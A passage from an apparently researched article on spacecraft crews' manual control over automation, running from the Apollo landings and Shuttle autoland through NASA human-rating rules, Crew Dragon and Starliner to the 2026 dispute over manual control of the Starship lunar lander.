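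The computer reported its own problem, which Remote Agent failed to do when it deadlocked 30 years later. Testing missed both problems for similar reasons. The MIT laboratory found that some people knew about the radar's electronics and others knew what a 15 percent loss of computing time would do to the landing software, but "these folks never got together on the subject." The laboratory's simulators also did not model the connection between the radar and the computer.

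### Why Armstrong took over

Neil Armstrong took control because an automatic descent would have ended in a boulder field around a large crater, according to a passage of the official mission report reprinted by History Moments (2011). The alarms were not the reason, but they made his job harder. He and Aldrin spent the early part of the approach dealing with them, and Armstrong said afterward that they had not been able to look properly at the landing area until they were below 2,000 feet. By then an error in the computer's estimate of its position had carried them about three nautical miles too far.

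Armstrong first hoped to land short of the crater, then decided he couldn't stop in time. At about 650 feet he switched to attitude hold and leveled the craft to keep its forward speed. At a little over 400 feet he entered P66. According to NASA's postflight analysis, he landed about 1,100 feet beyond and 400 feet to the side of where the automatic system would have put the craft. He had 40 to 50 seconds of fuel left and would have had to land or abort within 20 to 30 seconds. The takeover also ended the alarms, because the computer had less to calculate in P66.

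Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed under P65 because the computer's position was off by about four miles. That error alone would not have caused a crash, since a craft can land safely on smooth ground miles from its target, but P65 could not detect boulders. Armstrong reported very large rocks covering much of the surface, so Ragsdale's conclusion is reasonable, though the craft might have landed between them by luck.

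### One mode for all six landings

Eppler and Ragsdale agree that every commander landed using program P66, and Eppler adds that each used attitude hold. NASA's analysis confirms that the first two landings used P66. For Apollo 12, Eppler found no mention of attitude hold in the crew's conversation and inferred its use from the program they were running.

The commanders differed more in how they used P64. Armstrong shifted the landing point once, by accident. Pete Conrad on Apollo 12 shifted it seven times, Alan Shepard on Apollo 14 once, and Dave Scott on Apollo 15 a record 18 times. Eppler writes that on every mission the commander found the computer's original spot unsatisfactory.

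Automatic landing was a real option in the early missions. NASA's onboard checklist for Apollo 12 lists P65, the automatic landing program, as the phase after the approach, with readings for the crew to monitor. Mission planners also used the automatic landing as their standard of comparison. But Eppler's history describes no commander who planned to let the computer land, and the evidence suggests that the first two did not. Armstrong told a meeting of test pilots that he had been adamant about his "God-given right to be wishy-washy about where I was going to land." Conrad had chosen the center of a crater as the computer's target, assuming that the guidance would never be so accurate. The guidance was off by only about 600 feet, and he had to steer around the crater to a better spot. NASA eventually removed both P65 and P67 from the software to make room for other changes.

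On Apollo 14, the crew had to disable the computer's automatic response to the abort switch before they could descend. The switch was faulty and was sending false signals, and once the engine was running, the computer would have responded by flying the craft back to orbit. In less than four hours, Eyles wrote a series of commands that made the software treat an abort as already under way, so that it would ignore the switch. The crew entered them with 61 keystrokes. They would then have had to start any real abort themselves and fly it on the backup guidance system. Deep Space 1's managers refused a patch after one night of testing, but they could fly without it, while Apollo 14 would probably have had to give up its landing without Eyles's commands.

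### Professional standing or a better view?

The historian and engineer David Mindell argues in *Digital Apollo* that engineering was only part of the reason for this division of control. WorldCat's summary of the book describes test pilots and astronauts who wanted to be more than "spam in a can." According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, pilots' professional identity depended on the balance between an aircraft's stability and the pilot's control over it. Pilots often disagreed with spacecraft developers about whether an astronaut should be a "chauffeur" or an "airman." On this view, commanders landed by hand partly because they saw manual control as essential to being a pilot.

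The crew could see hazards that the guidance system could not detect. The landing radar measured height and speed, but did not detect individual rocks or small craters. Maps made from orbit were not detailed enough to show them either. Before Apollo 16, the best pictures of its landing site showed nothing smaller than about 20 meters across, so a boulder the size of a house could have gone unnoticed.

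This is a very strong argument for letting a person choose the landing spot, but a weaker one for having him fly the lander there. A commander could have picked a smooth area in P64 and left the touchdown to P65, but small rocks became visible only near the ground, and P65 offered no way to steer around them. Eppler also reports that a crew who had entered P65 could not switch to the shared control of P66. A commander who let the automatic landing begin would have given up his best means of correcting it, so taking over early was prudent even if he trusted the computer.

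The fact that the astronauts did not use P67 also counts against an explanation based mainly on status. If they had cared most about direct control, they could have used that program to get it. They instead accepted a mode in which their commands to every engine went through software.

Other evidence favors Mindell. On Apollo 14, Shepard took over even though the guidance was very accurate and he had changed the landing point only once. On Apollo 12, dust hid the ground from Conrad, who kept checking his sideways motion through the window and didn't notice the craft tilting by up to 10 degrees. In response, NASA gave P66 an option to stop horizontal motion automatically. The computer didn't need a view of the surface to do this, but by Eppler's account the later commanders stayed in attitude hold. Gene Cernan, who commanded Apollo 17, said that near the ground he might have landed on the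 backup guidance system even though a mission rule required an abort. He stressed that the commander was the one flying and making the decisions.

The commanders' reports can't fully settle the question. They judged the computer's landing spots too rough, but they had also trained to land by hand and expected to do so. Armstrong's avoidance of a boulder field is the clearest case of a person's eyesight preventing a likely disaster. Manual and automatic control can't be compared for the final descent onto ground the commander had already chosen, because no commander ever let P65, the automatic landing program, land the spacecraft. Shuttle pilots later left their automatic landing system unused at touchdown too.

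## From Shuttle autoland to Crew Dragon

The Space Shuttle's computers could steer it from orbit to the runway, and its autoland system could in principle fly it down to the surface. It still needed a crew to complete a landing, because astronauts had to switch on power units, lower the landing gear and release the drag chute, according to Kiko's House's *Space Saturday II* (2006).

In 30 years of Shuttle flights, no commander left autoland on until touchdown. In *Space Shuttle Automatic Landing Capabilities*, an entry in NASA's lessons-learned database, Pennington (1992) pointed out that the agency had never fully tested the system in flight. On the second mission, in 1981, the automatic mode stayed on for much of the descent and recovered from a low-energy state, meaning the gliding Shuttle had too little height and speed in reserve. The crew of the third mission, STS-3, tested the system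 much closer to the ground.

### Taking over seconds before landing

On March 30, 1982, Jack Lousma and Gordon Fullerton landed the orbiter Columbia at White Sands, New Mexico. Lousma turned on autoland at 10,000 feet and took manual control at 500 feet, according to AmericaSpace's *Not a Good Place* (2022). Pennington puts the takeover at 125 feet and says it was scheduled. If the orbiter was sinking at an average of 10 feet per second, taking over at 125 feet would have left Lousma 12.5 seconds before touchdown.

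The orbiter was on the right path and had the right energy when the software handed control to Lousma. But he had difficulty getting "into the loop," Pennington writes, and "an uncomfortable situation developed." During the rollout, the nose rose again after he had started to lower it.

Unfamiliarity with the cockpit is an unlikely explanation, since Lousma (2010) recalled in an oral history that he had been in charge of Shuttle controls and displays in the Astronaut Office. But a pilot also has to learn how the craft is responding in that day's wind and other conditions. A pilot who has been flying for several minutes already knows how far to move the stick and how soon the nose will follow. Lousma had to learn this during the flare, when the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent. Pennington thought anyone might have trouble retaking command during these maneuvers.

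The landing gear added to the tension by locking only a couple of seconds before touchdown. AmericaSpace's *Just Unreal What It Had Done* (2017) reports that planners had decided to lower it at a set airspeed instead of a set altitude, and it started to come down at about 100 feet. NASA went back to using altitude on later missions. Autoland did not cause the problem, since a person lowered the gear on the planners' cue, but software would also have needed the right cue.

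The pilot could avoid such a late handover by taking over earlier or by letting the software finish. NASA chose the earlier takeover, and later commanders flew the last few minutes of the descent by hand, which gave them time to get used to the controls.

Pennington argued for developing the second option as well, because NASA was planning longer missions and might need to land an orbiter without any help from its crew. He recommended testing every automatic function through touchdown and rollout to a complete stop. NASA planned a full test of autoland but cancelled it.

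Such a test would have been hard to make safe because the Shuttle landed as a glider and could not circle for another attempt. If the automatic landing failed, the commander might have had to take over even later than Lousma did, with the orbiter already off course. But without a test, NASA would have to rely on an unproven system if a crew ever became too ill to land.

### Landing an empty orbiter

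NASA became more willing to consider an automatic landing once it could be done without risking a crew. Columbia broke up during reentry in February 2003 after debris damaged its wing at launch. NASA then planned for the crew of a damaged orbiter to take refuge in the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Engineers also wanted a chance to save the orbiter. According to NASASpaceflight's *RCO* (2006), they completed the concept for landing it without a crew as early as 2004.

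Most of the necessary automation already existed. The main gap was that some commands could come only from cockpit switches. Engineers made a 28-foot braided cable that the astronauts could connect to the orbiter's control boxes before they left. Flight controllers or the onboard computers could then start the power units, lower the gear and release the drag chute. Although NASA called the system Remote Control Orbiter, the onboard software would have steered, not a pilot in Houston, while the ground supplied some of the commands that a crew normally gave.

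The cable first flew on STS-121 in July 2006. *Shuttle to Carry Tools for Repair and Remote-Control Landing*, a report published before the launch, said NASA did not expect to need it, and no crew ever did. Keeping the cable disconnected on normal flights also prevented a software error from lowering the gear during reentry, when open gear doors would have let hot gas into the orbiter.

The Soviet shuttle Buran needed no such addition. On November 15, 1988, it orbited the Earth twice with nobody on board and landed automatically on a runway near its launch site. This was Buran's only flight, according to NASASpaceflight. The flight showed that software could complete the whole landing of a winged orbiter, including lowering the gear, but a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Buran also avoided the problem Lousma faced because it had no pilot to take over.

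### What NASA's rules require

Human rating is NASA's process for certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. In a technical standard approved in December 2023, NASA (2023) sets out two rules on a crew's authority over automation:

- **Manual control (4.5.1).** The crew must be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft." NASA makes an exception for the part of the ascent within the atmosphere, if the vehicle's structural and thermal limits cancel out the benefits.
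- **Crew override (4.4.2).** The crew must be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation," including automatic aborts, when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event."

The condition in the override rule matters because a handover can be dangerous, as STS-3 suggested. Managers and NASA's technical authorities have to work out beforehand how the rule applies to each spacecraft, so astronauts don't have to judge in an emergency whether it permits an override. But the crew is bound by the designers' predictions of which handovers are safe.

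NASA also defines manual control. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight control system directly, so that they can choose any path the craft is capable of flying. Choosing among options provided by the guidance is not enough. Apollo's P66 program, in which the commander set the tilt and rate of descent, would probably meet this standard. Shifting the landing point in P64 would not, because the guidance still determined the path.

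According to NASA, the most robust arrangement is an independent flight control system that bypasses failures in the main one. A spacecraft without one can meet the minimum requirement and still leave its crew dependent on software that has failed.

Some decisions have to be automatic. If a rocket is about to fail catastrophically during launch, the system must start an abort without waiting for a person. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start one too, because they probably have more data than the automatic system.

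The rule on manual control has changed several times. A NASA presentation, *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, traces the wording through four versions.

| Year | When the crew had to have manual control |
|---|---|
| 1998 | During all phases of flight |
| 2003 | During ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allowed |
| 2005 | During all phases, if a person could fly within those margins without causing death or permanent disability |
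| 2008 | During all phases, except the atmospheric part of ascent if the margins negated the benefits |

Engineers argued most about the ascent. The Saturn rockets and the Shuttle let astronauts steer by hand during this phase, but no crew ever did so, and a flight rule prohibited it during the first 90 seconds of a Shuttle flight. In thick air at high speed, a small steering error can overload the structure. The guidance may already be following the only safe course, in which case manual control adds nothing.

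The 2023 standard kept the existing requirements unchanged. NASA left many of its experts' comments for a later revision, which it intends to align with its lunar plans and its growing use of commercial partners. SpaceX and Boeing had already tested the rules in practice with capsules that gave their crews different amounts of control.

### Crew Dragon's automatic docking

SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which first carried astronauts in May 2020, normally docks with the space station without a pilot. It navigates first by satellite positioning, then uses laser and thermal sensors to measure its position relative to the docking port. It approaches through a series of waypoints, where it can stop while people check its condition. The crew and ground controllers can command it to hold, retreat or abort the approach. In an abort, it fires its thrusters to move safely away from the station.

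With these commands, people can stop a docking without flying the capsule. NASA's standard similarly requires that the crew of a spacecraft be able, at a minimum, to make an approaching uncrewed spacecraft hold, continue or break away. A simple command is easier to give correctly under pressure than a long series of steering corrections, but it works only if the automation can still carry it out.

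On the 2020 test flight, Doug Hurley and Bob Behnken also tested manual control. Hurley maneuvered the capsule by touchscreen on launch day, while it was far from the station, and again the next day, about 220 meters from the docking port. He then returned control to the software, which completed the docking. The tests showed that a pilot could control a properly working capsule in orbit, but they did not include a manual docking or a takeover after a failure.

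NASA nevertheless gave Crew Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Hurley did fly the capsule, so it must have some manual control. The waiver may cover other phases of flight, such as reentry, or manual control that falls short of NASA's definition.

SpaceX flew the cargo version of Dragon for years before launching people in Crew Dragon. Those flights were useful evidence for the automatic approach to the station, but less so for docking, because the early cargo capsules stopped near the station and astronauts caught them with a robotic arm. Dragon first docked automatically in March 2019, on an uncrewed Crew Dragon flight.

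The record since then has supported NASA's decision. By June 2026, Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary from NASA's Office of Inspector General. ArcaMax reports that the capsule had docked autonomously every time. But these dockings can't show how useful a better manual backup would have been, because no crew has needed one.

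### Starliner loses its thrusters

Boeing's Starliner gives its pilots more direct control. Butch Wilmore, who commanded its first crewed flight, praised how easily pilots can switch between manual and automatic flight, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025). He also described a backup mode that connects the hand controllers directly to the small thrusters that turn and move the capsule.

Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on June 5, 2024, and spent about two hours that day testing the manual controls. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports that the plan for the following day included about an hour of manual flying near the station. Wilmore said he had been tempted to give the capsule a one, the best score on the Cooper-Harper scale that test pilots use to rate handling. NASA requires a rating of one to three only when no failures degrade the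 craft's control. The test therefore gave little evidence of how Starliner would handle when a crew most needed to fly it.

Those conditions arose during the approach on June 6, when thrusters began to fail while Wilmore was flying by hand. Berger quotes a description of the situation as "very precarious" in *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*. Five thrusters stopped working in all, which left Starliner unable to move forward toward the station and degraded its control of pitch and yaw, the up-and-down and side-to-side turning of its nose. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA's investigators concluded that Starliner could not dock unless some of the thrusters recovered.

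Starliner's fault protection had turned off the thrusters after detecting that they were not working properly. Turning off one bad thruster makes sense because the others can take over its work, but turning off several left the capsule without full control. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the most probable causes as propellant turning to vapor, valve seals that deformed and restricted the flow, and the number of firings the control software commanded.

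The investigators found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns, although a pilot who used the thrusters more could have made the last cause worse.

According to Central Florida Public Media's *Starliner's remarkable journey and the human factors of NASA missions* (2025), controllers then asked Wilmore to give up control so that they could reset the thrusters. This was a difficult request because the capsule was close to the station and already hard to control. The troubleshooting restored four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked.

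According to ArcaMax, manual control helped the astronauts deal with the failures, but no pilot could have moved the capsule forward with thrusters that the fault protection had switched off. Wilmore helped keep the situation under control, and ground controllers restored the ability to dock. The recovery depended on Wilmore, the controllers, and a radio link with almost no delay.

People also had to decide whether to continue the approach. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman later said the team had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. The investigators agreed with the decision to dock, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth immediately could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in greater danger. Software could have backed the capsule away on a preset rule. To dock instead, it would have needed some way to detect that backing away, usually the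 safe response, was now riskier than docking.

NASA brought Starliner home without its crew in September 2024, and it landed automatically at White Sands, where Lousma had taken over from autoland 42 years earlier. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the same axis. Neither a pilot nor a computer could have steered if the second thruster had also failed, and the investigators wrote that losing it would have killed a crew.

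In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the capsule lost maneuverability near the station and because of the financial damage. In June, the Inspector General expected Starliner to be certified no earlier than 2027. The next flight was to carry only cargo. The audit described the propulsion failures as still unresolved in March, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026).

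### Orion's fallback modes

NASA's Orion capsule, built for flights to the Moon, has several levels of backup. NASA's human-rating presentation describes the plans as of about 2011. If a common fault disabled the main flight software, a second system with different hardware and software would take over for launch, reentry and certain maneuvers in space. It would do only enough to get the crew through the crisis, assuming they could recover the main software later.

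Below that level, astronauts could keep breathing, communicate and control essential power without a computer. They could also steer an emergency reentry by rolling the capsule by hand, and manually fire explosive devices such as those that release the parachutes.

The simplest fallback is a ballistic reentry, in which the capsule stops steering toward its target and falls along a steeper path. It needs little navigation, but the crew endure stronger deceleration and may land far from the recovery team. A Russian Soyuz capsule made a ballistic reentry in 2003 after a system failure, and its crew had to wait in a survival situation because rescuers did not know exactly where they were. Engineers added a locating system, which helped when another Soyuz made a ballistic reentry in 2007.

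Artemis II, the first crewed Orion mission, also gave its astronauts a chance to test manual control in 2026. The flight plan called for them to fly the capsule by hand around the rocket's used upper stage soon after launch. Like the Dragon and Starliner tests, the exercise was a way to learn how a healthy craft handles before a later crew has to fly one near another spacecraft.

### The price of a manual backup

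A manual backup can protect a crew against faults in the guidance software and situations that programmers did not foresee. It is much less useful when the pilot also needs the part that failed, as with Starliner's thrusters. Its value depends on how many parts it shares with the automatic system. A direct link from the hand controllers to the thrusters can bypass a faulty guidance program, but a touchscreen that sends requests through the same program may not.

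More independence usually requires more equipment. According to NASA's standard, a person can't fly safely without displays, instruments, video or windows that show what the craft is doing. Engineers have to test both these and the controls in a realistic cockpit. They also have to check what happens at every possible switch between automatic and manual flight, since each one can introduce a new fault.

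Protecting the craft from its pilots' errors adds still more complexity. The 2003 rules required spacecraft to tolerate any two human errors, including failures to act. According to NASA's presentation, astronauts objected that similar precautions on the space station were overbearing and did little for safety. They argued that the main problem was inadvertent actions, such as pressing the wrong switch, and that protecting against every other error produced complicated systems that made new errors more likely. NASA narrowed the requirement to two inadvertent actions in 2005 and reduced the minimum to one in 2008.

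A manual mode requires continuing training. A crew whose capsule always docks itself gets its practice in simulators, and the manual mode may be of little help if the simulator behaves differently from the spacecraft. On Starliner, the Inspector General found shortfalls in flight simulator testing. NASA had a limited contractual right to Boeing's simulator training data but did not exercise it, so it never fully analyzed the failures in the simulations.

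The case for spending heavily on manual flight is fairly weak for a routine docking, because the capsule can usually stop or back away and the crew can wait while controllers study the problem. Starliner is an important exception, because its failures made backing away dangerous. But the most useful remedy there was a way to reset the thrusters, which designers can provide without asking astronauts to dock by hand. A Moon landing is different because the craft burns fuel continuously and cannot wait long above the surface.

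### The dispute over lunar landers

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build the lunar landers for Artemis. In March 2026, the Inspector General reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the Starship lander met the manual control requirement. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) noted that NASA and both companies had said little until then about their work on the landers.

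According to SpacePolicyOnline, NASA's tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend." The Inspector General warned that unless the two sides settled the matter before the critical design review, the design might "lock in automation as the only available landing method." Changing it later could be expensive and slow, giving SpaceX a reason to request a waiver. Blue Origin had not yet made the key decisions about manual control of its lander.

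The audit cited the use of manual control on all the Apollo landings, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. Armstrong had to avoid boulders that his landing radar could not detect, but a modern lander can carry sensors that map the ground for hazards, so the Apollo history is relevant but not decisive. Astronauts in Starship would also have a worse view than he did, because their cabin would be about 115 feet above the surface after landing, while Apollo's whole lander was only 23 feet tall. A pilot at that height would need cameras and other sensors to judge the last part of the descent, and the automatic system might use some of the same ones.

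However, a bad landing could be especially dangerous. Starship is 171 feet tall, and the Inspector General was concerned that it could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's South Pole. NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* adds that NASA cannot currently rescue a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface. If the hazard sensors failed or the software chose a poor site, astronauts without manual control would have to abort or accept the software's choice.

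NASA requires landers to be able to abandon a descent and return the crew without help from Earth, so an abort is a realistic option. The mission would give up the landing, but an abort might be safer than asking astronauts to take over in the last few seconds. Below a certain height or fuel level, though, an abort also becomes risky. Pilots who had been flying since higher up would be better prepared for that stage than pilots who took over during it, as STS-3 showed.

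Crew Dragon's waiver is a poor precedent for Starship because the lunar lander, unlike Dragon, will not have years of cargo flights behind it. NASA requires an uncrewed demonstration landing before the crewed one, but SpaceX does not have to include the life-support system or the elevator that takes astronauts down to the surface. The demonstration lander will therefore differ in weight from the crewed one, which makes it a less exact test of the landing software.

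NASA agreed to its Inspector General's recommendation to review the Dragon waiver for lessons, but in May 2026 the Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described the dispute as unresolved. Under the schedule NASA announced in February 2026, Artemis III will test one or both landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and the first landing will follow in 2028. The orbital flight can test docking and some manual flying, but it can't test the crew taking manual control near the lunar surface.
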